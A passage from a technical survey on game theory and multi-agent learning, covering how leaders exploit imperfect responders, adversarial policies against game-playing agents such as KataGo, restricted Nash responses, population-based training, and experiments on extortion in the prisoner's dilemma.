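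All these tests used similar designs, in which people saw the same kinds of numbers and made a single choice, so other games may need a different kind of model. Yang and colleagues also tried prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities, but defences based on it generally did worse than those based on quantal response. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, a combination of prospect theory and the weighted-sum model predicted people's choices best, although people distorted probabilities in a way that contradicted the usual theory. The broad finding that people spread their choices over several good replies is likely to transfer to other games, but the weights and precision should be fitted again for each new setting.

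### When the responder is a trained network

When a leader trains against a neural network, the network's mistakes affect the leader's reward, so training moves the leader towards policies where those mistakes increase that reward.

Suppose a network has learned to respond almost perfectly in the U/D game, but switches from R to L when the leader plays U 55% of the time instead of 50%. The leader learns to play U 55% of the time and earns 2.55 in training, more than any commitment could earn against an exact best responder. An exact best responder would reply to this strategy with L, and the leader would get 0.55. If the network instead switches at 45%, the leader learns to play U 45% of the time and earns 2.45 both in training and against an exact best responder.

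If the two errors are equally likely, the average training return is 2.5, the same as the theoretical maximum, so it gives no sign of a problem. The average return against an exact responder is only 1.5.

A leader can still learn to exploit a network that is accurate on average. Suppose a network replies correctly to every policy except those very close to 80% U, where it plays R by mistake. A random test would rarely find the error, but a leader that explored widely enough would, because it earns 2.8 there in training. The same policy would then earn it 0.8 against an exact responder. A network is also likely to be least accurate on policies that were rare in its training, and a leader that keeps changing will keep producing such policies. Training the responder against many stored versions of the leader, as in Best Response Shaping, probably reduces these errors.

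How much suboptimal replies matter in neural experiments mostly has to be inferred. The clearest sign that they matter is that Garcia Segura and colleagues' language-model shaper earned more in the prisoner's dilemma than any leader could earn against an exact best responder.

Weis and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Their extorting agents earned less than the corresponding limit for their game, but this doesn't rule out mistakes by their opponents, because the same policies might have earned even less against an exact best responder.

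Best Response Shaping provides evidence in the other direction. Its agents trained without self-play could also exploit the tree search, which they had not trained against, so they were not just reacting to the detective's errors. However, the tree search was also approximate.

### Testing a leader on a fresh responder

The most direct check is to freeze the leader, train a new responder against it from scratch, and compare both players' payoffs with those from training. Against the leader that learned to play U 55% of the time, the original network earned 0.45 by playing R, while a well-trained replacement would earn 0.55 by playing L. The difference of 0.1 is the original network's error. With the replacement, the leader's payoff would fall by 2, which is the amount that depended on that error.

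Both comparisons are necessary because, at the even mix, a new responder might earn the same as the old one but break the tie differently, leaving the leader 2 points worse off. Several new responders with different random starting points would be more likely to reveal this.

Meulemans and colleagues ran this kind of check by testing a finished LOLA policy on a new naive learner. They found that the policy's ability to extort did not depend on the opponent it had trained with.

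A fresh responder can reveal an error but cannot rule one out, since a network of the same design may make the same mistake. For example, if one learner misses the tiny gain from cooperating with a very greedy extortioner, a second could easily miss it too. A different algorithm or a longer training run makes the test stronger. In a small enough game, researchers can avoid the problem by calculating the exact best reply.

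Two other checks require no further training. A responder is not best-responding if it earns less than its security level, or if the leader earns more than the leader's best possible commitment payoff. The language-model opponent in the prisoner's dilemma failed both checks.

Training the leader against several responders at once may also help. If half of the leader's games are against the network that switches at 55% and half against the one that switches at 45%, playing U 55% of the time earns an average of only 1.55. Playing it 45% of the time earns 2.45 against both, so the leader learns the policy that also works against an exact responder. This works because the networks make different mistakes, so it would not help with a mistake they shared.

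### Planning for any nearly optimal reply

A leader that can put a limit on the responder's errors can prepare for the worst of them without knowing their cause. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study a responder that may choose any reply whose payoff is less than δ below the best available. The leader picks the policy x with the highest payoff after the worst of those replies:

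> Maximise over x the smallest u₁(x, j),
>
> where j is any reply with u₂(x, j) > (the responder's best payoff against x) − δ

In the U/D game with δ = 0.1, the leader should play U 45% of the time. The responder then gets exactly 0.1 less from L than from R, which is just enough to rule out L, and the leader earns 2.45. Protecting against errors of this size lowers the leader's payoff by 0.05.

How much payoff the leader loses by preparing for suboptimal replies depends on how strongly it can make the responder prefer each reply. Gan and colleagues define the inducibility gap, Δ, as the largest margin such that, for each of the responder's actions, the leader has a policy that makes that action better for the responder than every other by at least that margin. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that preparing for errors of size δ lowers the leader's payoff by at most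 δ/Δ if δ is smaller than Δ.

The proof constructs a policy that achieves this by mixing two others. The leader follows its ordinary best commitment with probability 1 − δ/Δ, and otherwise follows the policy that makes the desired reply best by a margin of Δ. The responder then prefers that reply by at least δ, so no error smaller than δ can change its choice. In the U/D game, Δ is 1 because always playing D makes R better by one point, and always playing U does the same for L. For δ = 0.1, the leader plays the even mix 90% of the time and D the other 10%, so it again plays U 45% of the time overall.

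Once δ reaches Δ, the leader's payoff can drop suddenly. In the U/D game, the robust payoff falls gradually from 2.5 to 2 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Beyond 1, the leader can no longer rule out either reply. Its best option is then to always play U, which guarantees it a payoff of 1.

The guarantee covers only errors smaller than δ. Against the logit responder with a precision of 5, the policy designed for δ = 0.1 earns about 1.7, well below the 2.11 the leader could get, because that responder often makes larger mistakes. COBRA relies on a similar limit and had the same weakness when people attacked targets it had ruled out. The leader could choose a larger δ, but it would give up more payoff than necessary against a nearly perfect responder.

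Simpler policies cannot always replace the robust optimum. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which the ordinary best commitment and the policy that maximizes the worst-case payoff over all replies both earn at least a quarter of the payoff range less than the robust optimum.

For a leader trained against a network, the gap found by a fresh responder could suggest a value for δ. That value would be a lower bound, since a better responder might reveal a larger error. Applying the theory here is also an extrapolation, because the proofs assume finitely many actions and a leader that can solve for its policy exactly.

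Even in finite games, finding the robust policy is much harder than finding an ordinary commitment, which a computer can do efficiently. Gan and colleagues prove that approximating the robust policy closely is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works for every large game. Their exact algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of replies, but is manageable when the responder has only a few.

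Worst-case planning is even harder with several followers. *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018) studies followers that see the leader's commitment and then settle on a Nash equilibrium in which each plays a single action. If they choose the equilibrium that is best for the leader, a computer can find the leader's policy efficiently. If they choose the worst one for the leader, the problem is NP-hard with two followers, and with three or more even a rough approximation cannot be computed efficiently unless P = NP. Because followers may have no exact equilibrium, *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) assumes only that they settle near one, which is a much weaker requirement. A single follower always has a nearly optimal reply if its payoff has an upper limit.

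## How badly does a best response to one opponent do against others?

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, with a stake of 1 per round. Against this player, paper wins an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 per round, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.1. The best response is to play paper every time, since mixing in anything else lowers the average. But a new opponent who always plays scissors beats that policy in every round. The responder wins 0.1 per round from the first player by becoming exploitable for 1 per round, ten times as much as the first player was.

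A smaller bias makes the trade-off worse. If the opponent shows rock 34% of the time and paper and scissors 33% each, always showing paper is still the best response, but it earns only 0.01 per round on average and still loses every round to an opponent who always shows scissors.

Training against a single opponent produces such policies because the reward depends only on what that opponent does. The rock-lover never switches to scissors, so the responder pays no penalty for being predictable. In longer games, an opponent may never create certain situations at all, and the responder's behaviour in them then has no effect on its return. If a poker opponent never raises in the last round of betting, a policy that folds its strongest hand to a late raise can still be a perfect best response. (A leader that plans for a perfectly rational responder overfits too, since it never sees that responder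 make a mistake.)

### Poker programs built to beat one rival

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how badly a best response to one opponent does against others in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The game has nearly 10¹⁸ states, too many to compute an exact best response. They instead had each of seven poker programs play about 5 million hands against a player that called and raised at random. They counted how often the program took each action in each group of similar situations, then computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game.

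Each response then played the full game against its target, the six other programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750.

| Target | Winnings from the target | Average against the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 |
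| S1239 | 106 | −11 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 |

All six best responses built against other programs lost to A60, a failed experiment with enormous weaknesses, and one of them lost by 557. They were built to exploit particular mistakes, which were not the ones A60 made. The near-equilibrium program won 93 from A60, although it was not designed to exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

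The three programs whose names begin with S are closely related, and the responses to them did much less badly. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and simplified game and differed only in how long the algorithm had run. Even so, the response built for S1399 won only 75 from S1239, about 30% less than the response built for S1239 did.

A best response to one opponent can also do well against a similar opponent. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) studied a version of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of conquest, in which players can't send each other messages. They trained a network, called the blueprint, to imitate human players. BRBot played a best response to the blueprint each turn, while SearchBot looked for an equilibrium among moves to which the blueprint gave high probability. The table shows the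 average score of one copy of each bot against six copies of an opponent. An evenly matched player would score 14.3%.

| Bot | Against the blueprint | Against DipNet | Against the other bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRBot | 69.3% | 67.3% | 11.1% |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | 51.1% | 17.2% |

BRBot did nearly as well against DipNet, an earlier network that also imitates people, as it did against the model it was designed to exploit. It did worse than an even match only against SearchBot, which doesn't play like a person, and that loss was mild compared with the poker results. BRBot chose only among moves that a human-like player might make, and it planned a best response for only one turn at a time. These limits probably kept it from playing too strangely.

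### Partners that learned together

Agents can overfit to each other even when nobody asks for a best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents to play laser tag in a maze, with each agent treating the other as part of its environment. They repeated the training several times, changing only the random seed, and then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another. If D is the average combined return of partners from the same run and O is the average for partners from different runs, the proportional loss is

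> (D − O) / D

Lanctot and colleagues call the effect joint-policy correlation. They paired agents that had not trained together, though all had trained on the same map with the same algorithm. On a small map where the players could see nearly everything, the combined return fell from 30.44 to 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On a larger map with more hidden from view, it fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 71.7%.

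The loss was close to zero in two other games. It was 0.3% when the agents collected apples and could not tag each other, and 2.2% when both had to reach a destination. In those games, what one agent should do hardly depends on what the other does.

The measure is limited in laser tag. A player gains a point for each tag and the tagged player loses nothing, so the combined return is the total number of tags. A drop in that total shows that the two policies are poorly adapted to each other, but not which one has the weakness or how much an opponent could gain by exploiting it.

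### Adversaries trained against one victim

Researchers can test this by freezing a trained agent and training a new one to beat it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), using simulated robots trained through self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a second humanoid tries to block it. The blocker trained alongside the runner won 47% of games. A new blocker trained against the frozen runner won 86%, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received.

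The adversary fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner usually fell over without being touched. To check that the runner was reacting to what it saw, Gleave and colleagues made it see the adversary in a fixed, ordinary position. With this change, the runner won 99% of games against the adversary, but the normal blocker's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%.

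The adversary had found a particular posture that the runner handled badly and that its self-play opponents had given it no reason to handle well. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the adversary's success, since opponents that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games against the same runner. But in sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses immediately, the adversaries did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three humanoid victims.

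In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% until just before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used enough search to play well beyond human level. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

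The adversary's success did not extend to other players:

| Opponent | Result for the adversary |
|---|---|
| KataGo, 4,096 positions searched per move | Wins 97.3% |
| Leela Zero, another superhuman program | Wins 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program | Wins 3.5% |
| Human amateurs | Loses |

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, as in rock-paper-scissors. A high win rate against a strong player is therefore poor evidence that an agent is strong.

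Many Go programs shared KataGo's weakness, including Leela Zero and ELF, against which the adversary had low win rates. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned the ring strategy without computer help. He used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other people later used it against ELF and several more programs. The adversary's way of reaching the weakness depended on how KataGo in particular would move. A person could adjust the plan to a different program, which the adversary's training had never required it to do.

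### A fixed opponent for a language model

More recent evidence from language models suggests the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on three zero-sum games (tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a simple negotiation game). Some models played against a fixed opponent, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, and others played against a version of themselves that kept improving.

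| Training step | Win rate against the fixed Gemini opponent | Self-play win rate against the model 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues take the rising win rate as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's habits instead of continuing to learn, but the win rates can't establish this. A model that was getting better at the games would also beat a fixed opponent more often, while a self-play win rate stays near 50% because the opponent improves too. Their better evidence is that models trained against fixed opponents stopped improving on broader tests of games and reasoning, and gained less than those trained by self-play. Even so, this plateau might only mean that the models had little left to learn from the fixed opponent. Testing the model against many unfamiliar players at each stage, as in the poker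 study, would distinguish between these explanations.

### Why a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound

A policy's exploitability depends on how much the best possible challenger would win from it. Any other challenger wins at most that much, so its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a challenger that never plays scissors can at best tie with a player who always plays paper, which gives a lower bound of 0 when the player's true exploitability is 1.

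*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) explains that calculating exploitability exactly has usually meant working through every branch of the game. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to work through, so researchers have to train a challenger instead. If the challenger does badly, either the policy is robust or the challenger missed the policy's weaknesses.

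Later challengers have often shown that an agent was more exploitable than earlier results suggested. The best exploiter of PsOpti4 known before 2007 won 75 from it, while the best response in the poker study won 137. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo tricked it into ending the game too early. When they blocked that trick with a hand-written rule, this adversary lost all 1,000 games. Another adversary, trained against the protected version, discovered the ring strategy and won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search.

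KataGo's developers then started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The ring adversary's results fell as low as 0 wins in 50 games. After about 50% more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the improved network, even with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

Two challengers can also give very different estimates for the same policy. In Diplomacy, expert human players averaged 22.5% against six copies of the blueprint over 35 games, while a trained exploiter reached at least 54%. The experts averaged only 5.7% against SearchBot. SearchBot took a minute or more per turn, which was too slow for training an exploiter, so Gray and colleagues trained one against a faster network that imitated it. That exploiter scored at least 42%, but this is a lower bound only for the imitation, which was weaker than SearchBot.

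In two-player Liar's Poker, a trained challenger won 56% of 1,000 hands against the agent Solly, compared with 52% of 100 hands for elite human players. Dewey and colleagues also tried a challenger with hidden layers four times as large, which did no better. It is therefore unlikely that the first challenger's network was too small, which makes 56% more convincing as a bound on how often an opponent can beat Solly. The bound is not guaranteed, because all the challengers learned by the same basic method and could all have missed the same weakness.

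When two players are in equilibrium in a zero-sum game, no other opponent can do better against one of them than the other does. The fallen robot beat the runner more often than the ordinary blocker did, so the runner and the ordinary blocker were not in equilibrium. This inference does not carry over to general-sum games, where a challenger may do well even if the victim made no mistake, as the driver who goes straight in chicken does.

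### Allowing for a wrong model

Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response as a cautious way to exploit an opponent's suspected habits. It assumes that the opponent follows a model of those habits with probability p and otherwise plays to win. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes the calculation as an ordinary game starting with a biased coin flip that only the opponent sees. If the coin lands one way, the opponent must follow the model for the whole game; otherwise, the opponent chooses freely. The responder's equilibrium policy in this modified game is the restricted Nash response, so any program that solves games of this kind can compute it.

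In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the model is the player who shows rock 40% of the time. If the responder shows paper with probability a and scissors with probability s, it earns 0.1(a − s) from the model. Its policy then depends on p as follows:

| Probability p of following the model | Restricted Nash response | Gain from the model | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 83.3% | One third each | 0 | 0 |
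| 83.3% to 95.2% | Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.067 | 0.33 |
| Above 95.2% | Always paper | 0.1 | 1 |

If the responder starts with equal thirds and moves a small probability, ε, from scissors to paper, it gains 0.2ε against the model, but a free opponent can now win ε from it. The change is worthwhile if 0.2p is greater than 1 − p, which gives the first threshold, p above 5/6. Once scissors has no probability left, the responder can only add to paper by taking from rock. Each extra unit of risk then gains only 0.05, so p has to exceed 20/21.

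The middle policy earns two thirds of the possible profit with one third of the risk. At p = 90%, the free opponent plays the two moves that can beat this policy, scissors about 63% of the time and paper the other 37%, but the responder still gains about 0.027 per round overall.

Johanson and colleagues prove that this is always an efficient trade, meaning that no equally safe policy can earn more from the model. Suppose a restricted Nash response can lose at most ε relative to the value of the game. The free part of the opponent plays whatever hurts the response most, so the response loses the full ε against that part. Any other policy with a worst-case loss of ε or less would do at least as well against the free part. If it also earned more from the model, it would earn more against the two combined, which is impossible because the restricted Nash response is already a best response to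 that combination.

They computed such responses for the same seven poker programs, choosing p for each so that the response was exploitable for about 100 in the simplified game. The last column shows the near-equilibrium program's average against the same group of seven as the previous column, counting a game against itself as zero.

| Target | Winnings from the target | Average against the other seven | Near-equilibrium program against those seven |
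|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 85 | 37 | 59 |
| PsOpti6 | 234 | 32 | 46 |
| A60 | 582 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 293 | 11 | 58 |
| S1239 | 111 | 52 | 54 |
| S1399 | 112 | 50 | 54 |
| S2298 | 31 | 57 | 62 |

Every average against the other programs is now positive. The responses to the two weakest targets won much less from those targets than before. For example, the response to A60 won 582 from it instead of 2,170. The responses to the S programs won almost as much from their targets as before. The response to S1239 won slightly more than the supposed best response had, which is possible because the earlier response was optimal only in the simplified game.

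The restricted response also did worse than the near-equilibrium program against the other seven in every row. A restricted response is therefore worth using only if the model of the opponent has a fair chance of being right, or if other opponents share the weakness.

Some evidence suggests that a best response to one opponent often does badly against others. Johanson and colleagues gave an adaptive player four restricted responses and let it choose among them during matches of 1,000 hands. Against two independently developed programs, it won more than the near-equilibrium program did. An adaptive player with four ordinary best responses did badly against the same two programs.

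Each response took less than a day to compute on a processor of the time, but the method requires a large sample of the opponent's play and a game small enough to solve. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) uses sampling to reduce the computation. Programs for very large games look only a limited number of moves ahead instead of solving the whole game. Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, show that existing robust-response methods fail when combined directly with this kind of search. Their method works during play, including against new strategies, and lets the user control how cautious the response is.

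### Responding to a growing population

A restricted Nash response protects against errors in one model. If there is no model, an agent can generate its own opponents. Lanctot and colleagues proposed a general procedure for this called policy-space response oracles, or PSRO:

1. Give each player one starting policy, such as choosing moves at random.
2. Play every combination of the players' policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
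3. Use the table to choose a mixture over each player's policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player as a best response to the other players' mixtures, add it to that player's pool and return to step 2.

The rule for choosing mixtures can determine whether the procedure ends. Suppose both players of rock-paper-scissors start with rock. If each new policy responds only to the latest one, the players add paper, scissors, rock and so on forever. If each new policy instead responds to an equilibrium of the table, they add paper, then scissors. The equilibrium is then an equal mix of all three, which no policy can beat, so the procedure ends.

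This second version, known as double oracle, reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game if every response is exact. It may have to add every possible policy first, as it does here. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that many games need far fewer policies. The guarantee does not strictly apply to their trained networks, which only approximate best responses.

An equilibrium mixture also gives some policies zero probability, so the next agent never trains against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the pool a minimum probability. To save time, they train a fixed number of levels in parallel, with each level responding to mixtures of the policies below it. With two players and ten levels, they train 20 policies at once. The table compares the resulting agents with the independent learners from the partner-swapping experiment.

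| Game | Loss with new partners, independent | Loss with new partners, population | Return with own partner, independent | Return with own partner, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small map | 34.2% | 5.5% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Laser tag, larger map | 71.7% | 15.0% | 20.2 | 18.7 |
| Gathering apples | 0.3% | 0.7% | 147.3 | 139.7 |
| Reaching destinations | 2.2% | None | 108.7 | 90.2 |

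The population removed most of the loss in laser tag. On the larger map, five levels did nearly as well as ten, with a loss of 15.6%, while three levels left a loss of 24.6%. In all four games shown, the agents did somewhat worse with their own partners than independent learners did, though returns with their own partners rose on one further laser tag map. The drop was largest, at 17%, in the game where agents had to reach destinations, even though overfitting had hardly been a problem there. A developer who knows that the agent will always play with the same partner would have little reason to accept lower returns.

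Neural fictitious self-play trains agents to learn best responses to each other's average play. In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, it won less from weak fixed opponents than the population methods did, but it eventually became less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that it learned a better mixture for situations deep in the game, while agents from their own population methods could mix only by choosing a whole policy at the start.

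The payoff table grows quickly with the number of players. With ten policies per player, it has 100 entries for two players and ten million for seven. The parallel version avoids storing the table, but it uses slightly outdated copies of the other policies.

Outside two-player zero-sum games, players who train for different equilibria may also coordinate poorly. Joint PSRO, from *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021), randomly chooses whole combinations of policies instead of mixing each player's policies separately. This random choice serves as the mediator in a correlated equilibrium. Each new policy is then a best response to the other players' policies across those combinations.

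### How much safety a larger population buys

The easiest defence against an adversary is to train the victim on it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against the ordinary blocker. Training on both opponents worked better, though the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. New adversaries beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original, now by lying down and tripping them.

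In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested whether training against a wider range of opponents would make an agent less exploitable. They trained a main agent against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent received as much training as the main agent, so the method required n + 1 times as much training as a single agent. They then froze the main agent and trained new adversaries against it.

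In a zero-sum version of laser tag, an adversary needed on average less than 60% as much training as its victim to overtake an agent trained by self-play. It needed almost twice as much training against an agent trained with a population of 80 opponents, so the defender used 81 times the computing power to about double the training the attacker needed. Adversaries that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, their results got worse after a while, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to unstable training, so population training did not look safer by every measure.

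The defence was much more efficient in Simple Push, a game where one player must work out which of two landmarks the other is heading for. Training against two opponents was enough to make the agent significantly more robust, and larger populations brought no clear further improvement. Czempin and Gleave think the number of opponents an agent needs depends more on how many distinct strategies a game allows than on how many states it has. Simple Push has only a handful of sensible strategies, while laser tag allows many variations.

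## How can a responder protect itself?

A leader profits from a best responder because the responder always chooses the reply that gives it the most under the leader's policy. If the leader expects the responder to sometimes choose differently, the leader has to allow for this when setting its policy. Suppose a proposer and a responder are splitting ten coins, and the responder, who thinks five each is fair, accepts a demand for nine with probability just under 5/9. The proposer then does better with an even split, which gets it five coins, than by demanding nine, which gets it slightly less than five on average. The same holds for any demand d above five that the responder accepts with probability just under 5/d.

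If a proposer demands nine coins anyway, a responder that follows the rule expects about 0.56 coins instead of the one it could have had for certain. An exact best responder would abandon the rule then, so the responder has to commit to refusing. This in effect makes it a leader, because it sets its rule for refusing first and the proposer replies to that rule.

### What refusal costs and when it pays

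Against the extortioner with χ = 3, a responder that always cooperates gets 1.91 a round and the leader gets 3.73. If the responder always defects, both soon get 1. Refusing thus lowers the responder's payoff by about 0.91 a round and the leader's by about 2.73. If refusing persuades the leader to accept fair terms worth 3 each, the responder then gets 1.09 more a round than it would by cooperating with the extortioner. Each refused round takes about 0.83 fair rounds to make up, so 60 refused rounds take about 50 fair ones.

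| χ | Responder loses per refused round | Leader loses per refused round | Responder gains per fair round | Fair rounds needed per refused round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.54 | 2.31 | 0.46 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 2.73 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 3.13 | 1.69 | 0.19 |

When a responder refuses extortion, the leader always loses χ times as much as the responder, so the responder loses least by refusing the greediest leaders. Mild extortion is harder to resist because the responder loses more by refusing and has less to gain from it.

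Refusal only loses if the leader has left its policy running and stopped adjusting it, or "gone to lunch," as Press and Dyson put it. A responder that can't tell whether this has happened has to consider how likely the leader is to change its policy. Suppose 100 rounds remain and the responder refuses for ten of them, then goes back to cooperating if the leader hasn't changed. Ignoring the few rounds it takes to switch, refusing raises the responder's expected total score if the leader has more than about a 9% chance of moving to fair terms.

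If an opponent might refuse extortion, Press and Dyson advise the leader to keep watching it and to lower χ if necessary. A leader trained in two loops also adjusts to its responder, but the responder trains only to earn the most against the current version of the leader. Its payoffs against later versions don't count in that training, so it has no reason to accept a lower payoff now by refusing. When two extortioners keep training against each other, each can benefit later from changing how the other plays, and their resistance can move them towards cooperation.

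### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds for money against one of four programs. The students did not know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program. Two programs were extortionate, with χ at 3 and 1.5, and two were generous. Against all four, the students would have earned the most by cooperating fully.

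| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Students' cooperation, all rounds | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| First ten rounds | 30.3% | 53.0% |
| Last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |
| Students cooperating fully in the last ten rounds | Under 14% | Over 63% |
| Students refusing to cooperate in the last ten rounds | A third | 1 in 30 |
| Programs' average earnings per round | €0.192 (χ = 3), €0.208 (χ = 1.5) | €0.235 (mild), €0.237 (strong) |

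Ten cents equaled one point in the usual payoffs, so the program with χ = 3 averaged 1.92 points, about half of the 3.73 it would have earned from full cooperation. Its opponents averaged about 1.28 points, when they could have earned 1.91. The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents but less than the generous programs.

Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' defections as costly punishment. Against the program with χ = 3, cooperating 10% less often cost a student 1.1 cents a round and the program 2.9 cents. They argue that slow learning cannot explain the difference between the two groups, since the generous programs were just as complicated and gave similar incentives to cooperate. More than half of the participants said a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

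However, simple reciprocity could account for most of the difference. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% after it had defected. A player who followed those two rates, without noticing the extortion or wanting to punish it, would in the long run cooperate in about 37% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 63% against the generous ones. Either way, refusing gained the students nothing, because the programs never changed their strategies.

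Human extortioners can change, but they may have reasons not to. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), some players could earn a €10 bonus for outcompeting their partners. The partners often defected in response to extortion, and without the bonus the extortioners would have earned less than generous players did in a treatment that offered no bonus. The bonus made extortion pay, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative in the last 19 of the 49 rounds.

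Refusal is also a weak defense when the leader can find another partner. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players could replace a partner. Of these 29 players, 13 became extortioners. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who did not extort, and their partners averaged 16.1.

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often tried to extort but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. This fits the difference between chicken, where the leader has no reason to back out, and the prisoner's dilemma, where an extortioner's commitment is easier to doubt.

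### Good replies with a guaranteed floor

A designer who does not know what opponents an agent will meet could ask for good performance against likely ones and a minimum against the rest. Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, turned this into three requirements for a learning algorithm in a repeated game:

- **Targeted optimality:** against a chosen class of opponents, it earns nearly as much as a best response would.
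- **Compatibility:** against a copy of itself, it earns nearly as much as in some Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.
- **Safety:** against anyone, it earns at least close to its security level.

The algorithm has to meet these targets with high probability after a fairly short learning period. MetaStrategy, which was proposed along with the targets, does so against opponents whose action probabilities never change. It begins by playing a version of Bully that can also commit to mixed policies. If that earns too little, it starts trying best responses. It then settles on a best response if the opponent looks stationary, stays with Bully if the opponent has yielded, and otherwise responds to the opponent's recent play. Whenever its average payoff falls below the security level, it temporarily switches to the policy that guarantees that level.

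In a tournament covering many kinds of games, MetaStrategy earned more than the other algorithms against every opponent except itself. But it always yielded to Bully in games like chicken. Yielding satisfies all three requirements, since it is the best reply to a driver who goes straight and earns exactly the security level. The safety requirement protects a responder from being exploited through its own mistakes, but not from a leader that plans around correct replies, because such a leader never needs to push the responder below its security level. Low swap regret has a similar limit, since it caps the leader at its commitment payoff, which is already 3.5 in chicken.

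A wider target class can even require the responder to give in to extortion. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham extended the first requirement to opponents that react to the last few rounds. Their algorithm, Manipulator, replaces Bully with a version of Godfather. When each algorithm tested played copies of itself, Manipulator earned the most. The new class includes extortioners that remember one round, provided that they sometimes try each action after every outcome. To meet its guarantee, Manipulator must find the best reply to them, which is to cooperate fully.

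This is sensible if the extortioner's policy is fixed. But if the extortioner chose its policy because it knew how Manipulator works, the guarantee made extortion profitable. Damer and Gini's method in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* offers more control over the first kind of risk. It balances a best response to a prediction against a worst-case guarantee, according to the agent's confidence in the prediction and the risk it will tolerate.

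### Punishing a bully at the lowest cost

Godfather punishes an opponent by holding it to its security level, whatever this costs Godfather. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, look for a cheaper punishment. The punisher sets a cap θ on the other player's payoff and, among the policies that enforce it, chooses the one that earns the punisher the most:

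> Maximise u₁(x, b(x)) over policies x, subject to u₂(x, b(x)) ≤ θ

Without the cap, this is the ordinary leader's problem. In games where players take turns moving through a tree of positions, with no chance events, the algorithm for finding the best commitment needs only a small change to find the best punishment.

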